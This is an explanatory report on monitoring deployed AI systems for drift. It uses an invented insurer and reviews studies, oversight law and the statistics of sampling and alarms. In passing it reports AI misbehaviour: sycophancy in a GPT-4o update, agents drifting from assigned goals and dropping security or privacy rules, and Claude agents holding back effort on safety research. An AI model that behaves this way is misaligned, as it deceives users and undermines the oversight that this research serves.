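An incident log records only what somebody noticed, so it is a poor way to detect gradual change. Suppose the insurer's weekly summaries show that the model sent 60% of claims to immediate payment in April and 70% in December. Suppose also that adjusters reread a sample of its decisions from each month and accepted 90% of them both times.

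The model may have come to favor speed, but a new version of the model, new instructions or a new mix of claims could also explain the rise. The steady 90% offers little reassurance, because the adjusters may have become less demanding.

| What changed | Example at the insurer | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier replaces it with a newer version | Run the same saved claims through both versions, with the same instructions |
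| The instructions, memory or accumulated context | A manager adds "avoid unnecessary referrals" to the instructions | Give the same model the same claims with the old text and with the new |
| The cases | A hailstorm brings in thousands of simple claims | Run April's and December's claims through one unchanged system |
| The judges' standard | Adjusters accept evidence in December that they would have questioned in April | Have adjusters judge old decisions again without knowing their dates |

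Several of these can change in the same month, so the insurer has to vary one and hold the others constant. To do that, it needs the old claims, the old decisions and the instructions in force at the time.

### A new version of the model

Many companies use a language model over the internet, and the supplier can replace it without the customer installing anything. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. Both models are long outdated, but the study and the argument it started are still a good introduction to the pitfalls of this method.

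Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also seemed to get worse at programming. The share of its solutions to 50 easy problems that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

Many people took this to mean that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study's first version, argued that only its behavior had changed. The June model put quotation marks around its code, which help a web page display the code but stop it from running. The study counted these answers as failures without checking the code inside. Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, and 70% of the June solutions then passed, compared with 52% of the March solutions. GPT-4 had become better at solving the problems, although it followed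 the instruction to supply only code less reliably.

The first version of the study also tested only prime numbers. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always "composite", so neither could tell primes from composites. But when Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own, the March model still scored 84% overall.

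The choice of numbers probably explains much of this disagreement. The critics left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about four-fifths of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which makes them easy to recognize as composite. The insurer's choice of saved claims could mislead it in a similar way. If those claims were all honest, a new version that paid every claim would get a perfect score.

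The critics agreed that a change in a model's behavior can do as much damage as a loss of ability, because people build their work around what the model used to do. If the insurer's payment software is built to read the single word "pay", a new version of the model that adds a polite sentence will break it.

Some answers also change by chance. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to a set of opinion-poll questions changed. When the same version was run twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

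Average scores can hide changes too. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, yet 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. The insurer should compare decisions claim by claim and run each claim more than once. It should also repeat the comparison regularly, because comparing two dates can't show when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) put benchmark questions to ChatGPT monthly and daily for this reason.

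### The update that users liked

Rerunning saved cases reveals only the changes that the tests measure. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people too much. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released a model update. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests that informed the release measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well.

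Users' approval was weak evidence on this point, because people often like being agreed with. It may also have helped cause the problem. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals, and the company believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

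OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. An insurer with one claims manager would be unlikely to notice as quickly, especially since OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it.

OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good. That seems sensible, although the account doesn't mention how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. The insurer might at least ask its most experienced adjusters whether the model's notes read differently after an update.

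### The same model after a long day

A model's *context* is all the text it processes to produce an answer, including its instructions and the conversation so far. An unchanged model can behave differently as its context grows. The simplest way to test for this is to keep the last message the same and change only what came before it, as *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) does.

This kind of change can build up from one claim to the next if the insurer's model runs as a single agent that works through claims all day or keeps notes from earlier weeks, but not if it starts each claim with a blank context.

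Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. They built the stock-trading simulation that Menon and colleagues later used, with either profit or low emissions as the goal. The messages that pressed for the other goal never ordered the agent to switch. The researchers also ran each agent without this pressure and compared the two:

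*drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − share invested in line with it under pressure*

An agent that invested 80% in line with its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. Agents that did better under pressure scored zero. When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With the emissions goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agents that this was their only goal and that they should ignore the other one significantly reduced drift in every model.

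Newer models mostly withstood this pressure unless they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues found that some of this inherited drift was a failure to act. In one version, the agent had to buy low-emission stocks for a while and then switch to pursuing profit. Most of the models that took over after the switch spent new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks. An insurer that sampled only new decisions would miss a similar failure, such as a model never returning to a claim that was wrongly put on hold.

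A quick test of obedience didn't reliably predict which models would drift. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at keeping to its original goal when a user openly contradicted it, but it drifted in several of the longer simulations.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents under pressure from the files they were working on. The agents completed 12 tasks in random order under a rule that favored one value over another. Under one rule, they had to make payment software faster by skipping a repeated security check, while comments in the code gave reasons to keep the check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth task. Two other models rarely broke it.

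Agents mostly drifted toward security and privacy and seldom away from them, though one model, Grok Code Fast 1, stopped protecting privacy when it read comments arguing that full data was more useful. Without the comments, violations were mostly rare, so the number of tasks alone seems to matter less than the arguments an agent reads. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that their programs were small and their rules somewhat contrived. But insurance files also contain many comments, and a model that reads "customer has called four times, please just pay" all day is under similar pressure.

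### Does a change of manner matter?

*Persona drift* is a change in the character or manner a model shows. It can begin early. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a finding of significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

How far a model drifts from its usual character depends a good deal on the subject of the conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three openly available models. They tracked the models' internal activity along a direction that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters, such as ghosts and bards. The models moved a long way from the assistant in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, but only slightly when helping with code or writing. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on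 their previous position. This is fairly reassuring for an insurer, because most of the messages its model receives are about practical matters such as burst pipes.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 long sessions of real work with AI agents, mostly writing software, that people had donated. The researchers copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, so the original session was unaffected. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. An AI judge scored how closely each answer kept to an assistant's usual manner, from zero to three. For example, a model asked for its favorite programming language after the filler would answer that it had no preferences, but after the real session it might choose Python.

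In one very long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text than after the filler. When the team followed Claude Sonnet 5 through all 57 sessions, the change had appeared by a tenth of the way in and then shrank slightly, so it doesn't seem to build up gradually. The average gap was only 0.165 points, and AI judges from different companies disagreed on its direction.

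A preference for Python is also not a change in priorities. Ding and colleagues did find some practical effects of long sessions. Some models wrote much longer answers or ignored a request for a single line of code. But agents that continued the same task called their software tools more accurately, because the earlier text contained details they needed.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring priorities. They asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, 54.7% of GPT-5's stated positions had changed. After it researched political topics on the web, only 1.7% of its stated positions had changed, but 9.9% of its choices in related tasks had.

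The 1.7% could easily be due to chance, since it is smaller than the difference Chen and colleagues saw when they ran the same model twice. If the gap between 1.7% and 9.9% is real, the insurer should watch what its model does with borderline claims and not rely on asking it how much it values caution.

### Different claims, different judges

A change in the cases can look exactly like a change in the model. Suppose the insurer's model immediately pays 80% of simple claims, such as a cracked windshield, and 40% of all others. In April, half the claims are simple, so it pays 60% overall. After a hailstorm, three-quarters are simple:

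*0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%*

The change in the mix of claims would account for the whole rise, even though the model treats each type of claim as it did before. Comparing recent simple claims with earlier ones would reveal this, provided that "simple" still means the same thing. Statistical alarms can also detect a change in the mix, but they can't show whether the decisions have become worse.

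The standards people use to judge a model can change as well. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals who work with language models grade a model's attempts to pick out names from tweets. As they graded, the participants kept changing their minds about what counted as good. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria.

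Two participants had decided that everything the model picked out must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of it be proper nouns. That may have been a reasonable correction to an unrealistic rule, but graders who adjust their standard to fit the model's usual output can't use it to tell whether the model has become worse. Graders may also be tempted to stay consistent for its own sake. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to match earlier grades.

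Shankar and colleagues compare their participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read more essays, and doubt that the participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time. Their study covered nine people in a single session, so it cannot show how standards change over a year. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people revised their criteria after seeing outputs, but questions how much of this was genuine drift rather than a reaction to the particular examples.

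The insurer can check separately whether its adjusters' standard and the system's performance have changed. It has the current system decide April's claims again, shuffles the old and new decisions together, and asks today's adjusters to judge them all without knowing which are which. Suppose they accept 96% of the old decisions and 90% of the new ones. In April, adjusters accepted 90% of the same old decisions, so the standard has become more lenient. Today's adjusters also accept fewer of the new decisions than the old ones for the same claims, so the system has become worse. The weekly summaries stayed at 90% because the two changes offset each other. Adjusters might remember a few of the files, but probably not enough to spoil the result.

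### Measuring values in real conversations

Saved cases leave out whatever customers have started asking since. An alternative is to measure the values a model expresses in real use. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines a value as any consideration about what is desirable, as opposed to what is true, that seems to guide a model's answer. The researchers started with 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgment more than facts. Claude then labeled the values in each conversation.

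Labeling the conversations produced 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Human reviewers found that the labels fitted the conversation 98.8% of the time. That supports the individual labels, but another labeler might have picked out different values that fitted just as well.

The values Claude expressed depended heavily on what people asked for. "Healthy boundaries" came up especially often in relationship advice, and when a user valued authenticity, Claude tended to express it too. If more people asked for relationship advice next year, "healthy boundaries" would become more common even if Claude had not changed.

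In a follow-up study, Anthropic made some of these comparisons easier by grouping the thousands of values into four scales, based on which values tend to occur together, such as "warm" and "encouraging". According to The Decoder, the study covered 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May 2026, divided evenly among three Claude models and 20 languages, and found systematic differences between models and between languages. Comparing these results with those from 2025 would not measure drift, because the models and the mix of languages are different.

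To detect drift, researchers would have to keep the labeling model and its instructions fixed, compare similar requests, and relabel some old conversations to check that the labels haven't changed. Anthropic's 2026 pilot is an early version of such a system. In it, Claude answers a fixed set of questions from outside researchers about a sample of conversations.

Even a real shift in the values a system expresses might not change what it does. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested often wrote down a rule and then broke it, so a labeler that read only their notes might have recorded that they respected rules. The insurer would learn more from the share of borderline claims that its model sends to an adjuster.

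### Value drift in ordinary workplaces

There is strong evidence that suppliers' updates change models' behavior, and OpenAI's account shows that this can include basic behavior such as how readily a model agrees with people. Unlike the sudden change from an update, value drift is gradual, and it builds up only if something carries it from one case to the next, such as a memory, a growing conversation or a series of small edits to the instructions. If nobody alters the model or its instructions and every claim starts with a blank context, processing another 10,000 claims will not change the model's priorities.

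The goal drift experiments show that accumulated text can change an agent's priorities, but the researchers chose the conflicts and supplied the pressure. Ding and colleagues used real sessions but mainly measured the model's manner. Perhaps the nearest example from real work is the group of Claude agents at Anthropic that held back effort on safety research. A change of priorities spread through their shared notebook, but it began with a single decision instead of building up gradually.

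None of these studies followed one system through months of ordinary work while tracking its instructions, cases and judges. Gradual value drift in workplaces is plausible, particularly for agents with long memories, but nobody has shown that it is common. Few organizations can find out, and Rao and colleagues list detecting drift as an unsolved problem in monitoring. When a system's choices seem to have shifted, an update, an edited instruction or a different mix of cases is a more likely cause than drift and is usually easier to check.

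The claims manager starts with the instructions and asks for the April version. There isn't one, because three people have been editing the same document since spring and saving over it.

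## What surveys and workshops say about checking, and what the law requires

Overwritten instructions like the insurer's are an ordinary problem. At a US government workshop in 2025, somebody asked how to keep an AI system's documentation up to date as the system changes. The question appears in NIST AI 800-4, for which Rao and colleagues asked people who build, use and study AI systems what makes monitoring hard.

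### The NIST workshops

The team held three online workshops in April and May 2025. It invited 33 experts from federal agencies to one and 26 outside experts to another, and 157 people attended the third. (These figures add up to 216, although the text also gives a total of over 250, about 200 of them from outside government.) Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. Two reviewers sorted the comments, together with excerpts from 87 papers, into six categories of monitoring:

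- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether the service stays up and runs consistently.
- **Human factors:** how people and the system interact.
- **Security:** whether the system is open to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and policies.
- **Large-scale impacts:** its wider effects on people.

Operations and compliance received little attention in either the workshops or the papers. This may be a good sign for operations, because software teams have monitored outages for many years and may see little left to discuss. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. The adjusters who stopped rereading files would count as a human factors problem.

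Attendees wanted to know how people's behavior changes as they get used to a system, and thought organizations made too little use of the usage data they already collect. One attendee expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Surveys may therefore miss problems like the insurer's overpayments, which don't make customers unhappy.

The difficulties with drift were mostly practical. To detect a decline, an organization needs a baseline, a rule for how large a change should prompt a review, and cases with known correct answers. Attendees reported a shortage of such answers, which often arrive late or are expensive to produce. The insurer could get some by investigating claims it has already paid, but it would have to pay adjusters to reopen closed files.

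Logs can be hard to piece together because the parts of an AI system often run in different places. To work out how one wrong payment happened, the insurer might need records from its scanning software, the model's supplier and the payment system. If an adjuster pasted the claim into a chatbot on a personal account, none of those records would show it.

Organizations also have weak incentives to check for misbehavior. Attendees said that suppliers won't build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and that companies gain little by reporting their own incidents. One complained that an organization can take months to approve a study, even one exempt from the full rules on human subjects research.

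Several people asked who should do the monitoring. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Some experimental evidence suggests that leaving this unclear does harm. *The silent threat of AI complacency* (Wright, 2026) describes six experiments by Khanh Le and Werner Kunz with more than 1,300 participants. People were significantly more likely to accept an AI system's output, including its errors, when it was unclear who was responsible for checking it. People in closely linked teams also tended to assume that someone else would catch mistakes. At the insurer, the adjusters could easily assume that the claims manager samples the decisions, while the manager assumes that the adjusters do.

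The NIST material is limited as evidence about practice because it records what experts worry about, not how many organizations monitor their systems or how well they do it. At the largest workshop, where the 157 attendees could choose more than one role, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as working for organizations that deploy or distribute AI. The attendees probably didn't include anyone like a claims manager with a caseload.

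BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 38% of organizations have an AI governance program and that 75% had an AI failure in the past year. BSI is a standards body that sells certification, so it has a financial interest in the subject. A company can also have a governance program without anyone checking the AI's work.

### Asking workers whether they check

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each participant described three tasks, and 936 of these examples were usable. For each task, the researchers asked whether participants had done "any reflective/critical thinking" while using the AI tool, and gave reflecting on the tool's output as an example. Participants answered yes for 555 tasks (59%).

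That figure doesn't measure how often people checked the tool's output, because some participants counted planning a request to the tool as critical thinking. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 described comparing the output with other information, and 23 described looking up the sources the tool had cited. The researchers had shown everyone examples of critical thinking beforehand, such as verifying a piece of code. This helped people recognize it in their own work, but may also have hinted at the right answer.

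Participants rated their confidence in the tool's ability to do each task from one to five. Each extra point went with a change of −0.69 in the log odds of reporting critical thinking:

*e<sup>−0.69</sup> ≈ 0.50*

The odds of reporting critical thinking halved with each extra point of trust in the tool. Someone with a 60% chance (odds of 3 to 2) would have a chance of about 43% (3 to 4) if they trusted the tool one point more. Each extra point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task raised the odds by about 30%.

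This is consistent with complacency but doesn't establish it. People may be confident in the tool because the task is easy, and an easy task may need little thought.

The reasons people gave for not thinking critically may be more useful than the percentage. Trust in the tool came up in 83 of the 319 responses and lack of time in 44. A sales representative feared losing their job if they missed a daily quota. A marketing writer left verification to another part of the team, which was reasonable if that part of the team knew it was responsible for checking. Others wanted to check but didn't know the subject well enough, so more time alone would not have helped them.

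For a larger survey, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,503 US adults in May 2025. The sample matched the general population, not just workers, and fewer than half used generative AI for work. An open question asked directly whether, why and how people check the results. Of 890 valid answers, 75% indicated checking at least sometimes, including 13% that said "always", and 24% indicated checking rarely or never.

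Many of the checkers said little about how they checked. A quarter of all the answers mentioned comparing the results with another source, and another 11% described checking when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that waiting for something to look wrong fails when the errors are hard to see. Someone who checks this way would miss the insurer's swapped dates, because 5 April looks as plausible as 4 May.

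One respondent wrote that they had checked at first but had become "more trusting" after using AI for a long time. This is only one comment, but it is similar to what happened at the insurer over the year.

### Why a yes is weak evidence

In a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which Wright also reports, two in three people said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. This survey and the previous one could both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because a person who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say that they sometimes check and that they have relied on unchecked output. An insurer that wanted a reassuring number could therefore choose the previous survey's question.

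Questions about effort have the same problem. In the examples Lee, Sarkar and colleagues collected, people said evaluating quality took less effort with AI in 55% of the cases where it was relevant. But *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which most people who used AI frequently saw no change in mental effort. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues asked about particular tasks, while Gallup asked about work in general.

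"Checking" also covers very different acts. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who failed to fix a silent fault had done some checking of their own, so they could truthfully have answered yes to a survey question about whether they check. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) found a related gap among university students, who strongly endorsed verifying AI output but reported less growth in their ability to judge its accuracy.

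Some people will also exaggerate how much they check. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey by the software company WalkMe, which found that employees have largely stopped faking AI expertise. This means that a noticeable number used to fake it. Employees whose company requires them to check every answer have a stronger motive to exaggerate, because admitting that they skip checks means admitting to a breach of policy.

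These pressures mostly lead people to overstate how much they check, so admissions of not checking are more credible than claims to check. The 24% who told Kelley and colleagues that they rarely or never check had little reason to make that up. If a quarter of the insurer's adjusters said the same in an anonymous survey, the claims manager should treat that figure as a minimum, but would learn very little if all of them said they checked.

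### Oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some oversight of *high-risk* AI systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act divides the oversight duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

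| Article | Who must act | Main duties | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, interpret its output, override it and stop it | What result counts as effective |
| 26, deployers | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent and trained people with authority and support, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months | How many cases to check and how much time to allow |
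| 72, monitoring after sale | Provider | Collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime | Which measurements to take, how often, and what decline is too large |

Article 14 names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, because training and instructions failed to prevent the bias in the older experiments.

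The most important gap is that the Act requires people to oversee these systems "effectively", but these articles don't require anyone to measure how many faulty decisions an overseer catches. One overseer of a recruitment system could catch 90% of them and another only 20%, even if both had the training, authority and stop button that the Act requires. The employer might never find out which overseer it has.

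One reason to leave the word undefined is that a single required catch rate would make little sense for both a recruitment tool and a safety component in a machine. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and technical standards could set the required rates for each use. Researchers have also proposed frameworks for designing oversight, but a deployer can comply without adopting one.

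The Act is more specific about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks matter because people in teams readily assume that a colleague has checked.

Article 26 has a weakness when failures are silent. A deployer must suspend a system and alert the provider and the authorities once it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but a silent failure gives it no such reason. The deployer must also monitor the system based on the provider's instructions, so vague instructions could lead to very little monitoring. It need only keep logs for six months, which is short for detecting gradual change. A company that kept only the minimum would have deleted April's logs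 by December.

Monitoring under Article 72 depends partly on the data deployers pass on. If a call center records complaints about an AI system as "slow service", the provider may analyze its data carefully and still find nothing wrong.

### When the duties apply

The rules for high-risk systems are not yet in effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

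EU lawmakers said they made the amendments partly because the technical standards were late. Those standards might have explained what effective oversight means in practice.

The same regulation softened a duty that covers ordinary AI systems too. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough *AI literacy*, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. Now they must take measures to help staff develop this literacy. Lawmakers argued that a strict duty didn't suit every company and particularly burdened small ones.

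If the invented insurer operated in the EU, Articles 14, 26 and 72 would probably not apply to it even after 2027, although its model could wrongly refer customers to the fraud team. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims for burst pipes and dented cars.

### A rule for US federal agencies

The US government set a more concrete monitoring rule for its own agencies in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Rao and colleagues cite the memorandum in a footnote as the source of continuous monitoring requirements.

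The memorandum applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. After deployment, agencies must keep testing these systems and have people review them periodically. They must design the tests and reviews to detect changes in the system, its data or the context in which staff use it.

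The memorandum comes closer than the EU articles to naming what goes wrong in routine use, because an agency following it would have to look for input drift as well as errors. But it requires the testing and review only "where feasible". It also doesn't set a number of cases to review or a catch rate, so an agency could review five decisions a year and say that it reviews them periodically.

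## What sampling and alarms can detect in principle

An overseer who reviews only five decisions a year will almost certainly miss a rare fault. They can use a short formula to calculate how many decisions to review, based on how common faults are and how often a reviewer recognizes one.

### How many claims to read

Let *p* be the prevalence of faults and *d* the reviewers' catch rate. A claim picked at random is faulty with probability *p*, and the reviewer recognizes the fault with probability *d*, so one review finds a fault with probability *pd* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *pd*. If the reviews are independent, all *n* of them find nothing with probability (1 − *pd*)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

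*1 − (1 − pd)<sup>n</sup>*

Suppose that 0.5% of the insurer's 10,000 weekly claims are faulty, which is 50 claims, and that adjusters reread 200 random claims a week with a catch rate of 40%. That rate is an assumption, although it is close to the 39% of silent faults that programmers fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Then *pd* is 0.002, and the chance of finding anything in a given week is

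*1 − 0.998<sup>200</sup> ≈ 33%*

In two weeks out of three, the claims manager's Monday summary would show no errors. Reviewers would need to check about 1,500 decisions, which takes 7.5 weeks, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. By then the model would have made about 375 faulty decisions.

A single find can look like a one-off. If the manager wants three before suspecting a pattern, the average wait is 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500 reviews, or 7.5 weeks, but the insurer would need about 16 weeks to have a 95% chance of at least three finds.

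Improving the accuracy of reviews helps about as much as doing more of them. Adjusters who recognized every fault would need only three weeks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies the same formula to proposed audits in which auditors question research teams at AI companies to see whether anyone on the team understands the work that AI did for them. If 25% of projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. These figures assume that the auditors recognize every failure they come across.

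Vets have used this reasoning for decades to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection. They can't test every cow, and no test is perfect. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that vets therefore choose a "design prevalence", a low level of infection that they want to be confident of detecting, and calculate the chance that their testing would have found infection at that level. The insurer could likewise decide how many faulty claims a week it is unwilling to miss, and then how many claims to reread.

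If 1,500 reviews find nothing, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of claims are faulty, provided that reviewers catch 40% of the faulty claims they check. If they catch only 10%, the insurer can be equally confident only that the rate is below 2%, or 200 faulty claims a week.

One positive test also doesn't show that prevalence is above the chosen level, as *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* points out. Even if only 0.1% of claims were faulty, 1,500 reviews would find at least one fault 45% of the time.

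### Looking in the right place

Faults are often concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose that all 50 faulty claims are among 200 that include bills from repair shops with an unusual date format. A quarter of that group is faulty, so 100 reviews there would find at least one fault with probability

*1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.4)<sup>100</sup> = 1 − 0.9<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.997%*

Adjusters would find about ten faults on average, enough to notice that they all involve dates. If they spread the same 100 reviews over all claims, they would have an 18% chance of finding at least one fault.

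The gain is smaller when the risky group is only somewhat riskier. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, which covers a fatal brain disease of deer, assumes that animals that died from causes other than hunting or slaughter are five times as likely to be infected as the rest. A 40% chance of detecting the disease in an area then takes 17 samples if 80% of them come from that group, and 50 if only 10% do.

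The insurer benefits only if it knows which group to look at. Sorting claims into types and reviewing each type equally barely helps. With 50 types of 200 claims each and four reviews per type, the chance of finding at least one fault is about 34%, compared with 33% when claims are picked at random. If the manager guesses wrong and spends half of the 200 weekly reviews on a type that has no faults, the chance drops to about 18%.

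*ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to check whether an outside company trained a model as agreed, found a similar drawback in simulations. Using an uninformative signal to choose which training steps to check required more checks than choosing steps at random.

An insurer reviewing claims handled by AI might get useful clues from a clerk who keeps correcting dates, a cluster of complaints or a new repair shop. But it should keep some of its reviews random, because faults may also occur where nobody has thought to look. Random reviews also give it an unbiased estimate of how common faults are overall, which reviews of suspicious claims can't do.

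### Forty true flags and 199 false ones

Software can read all 10,000 claims. Suppose that a better monitor than the insurer's present one flags 80% of faulty claims and wrongly flags only 2% of good ones. Each week it would produce

- true flags: *50 × 80% = 40*
- false flags: *9,950 × 2% = 199*

Only about one flag in six is real, because good claims so greatly outnumber faulty ones. If *s* is the share of faulty claims that the monitor flags and *f* the share of good claims that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are real is

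*ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)f]*

The share of flags that are true falls as the claims model improves. If the supplier fixed nine-tenths of the faults, the same monitor would raise four true flags a week and about 200 false ones. The adjusters would check about 50 false alarms for each real fault, and would start to expect any given flag to be false.

Even so, the monitor makes review far more productive. A random sample of 239 claims contains about one faulty claim, while the 239 flagged claims contain 40. If adjusters catch 40% of the faults, they would find 16 a week among the flagged claims and about one every two weeks in the random sample. The actual catch rate might be higher, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, or lower if the adjusters have stopped taking flags seriously.

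The monitor also misses ten faulty claims a week. If the monitor is a language model that misreads dates the same way the claims model does, all ten could be claims with swapped dates. The insurer therefore still needs to reread some unflagged claims. Making the monitor more sensitive would reduce the misses but add to the 199 false flags.

### Alarms for gradual change

Counting the faults that reviewers find is a slow way to notice that a system is getting worse. If prevalence doubled to 1%, the insurer's reviewers would find an average of 0.8 faults in their 200 weekly reviews instead of 0.4, and in most weeks they would still find none or one. The insurer would need about 24 weeks of reviews to have an 80% chance of noticing the change, even if it accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm.

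Statistical alarms work better on figures that the insurer has in large numbers, such as the share of borderline claims that the model pays immediately. The simplest is the control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s:

1. Record the figure every week while the system is working well.
2. Calculate its average and its standard deviation, which measures how much it usually varies from week to week.
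3. Draw one line three standard deviations above the average and another three below it.
4. Investigate whenever a week's figure falls outside the lines.

Suppose the model normally pays 40% of borderline claims immediately, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Alarm limits set three standard deviations from the average would be 34% and 46%, so a lasting rise to 42% or 43% could continue for months without triggering an alarm.

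A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, notices such a rise sooner because it adds up small deviations:

1. Each week, subtract the normal average from the new figure and divide by the standard deviation.
2. Subtract an allowance, usually half the size of the change that matters. To detect a change of one standard deviation, the allowance is 0.5.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it falls below zero.
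4. Investigate when the total passes a limit, such as 5.

| Week | Borderline claims paid immediately | Standard deviations above normal | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 43% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 41% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 44% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 42% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 43% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 43% | 1.5 | 5.5 (alarm) |

No single week comes near 46%, but seven slightly high weeks in a row are enough to trigger the alarm. A second running total detects falls in the same way.

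*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the average time the two methods take. With one measurement a week, the figures are in weeks.

| Size of the change | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| Half a standard deviation | 155 | 38 |
| One standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| Three standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

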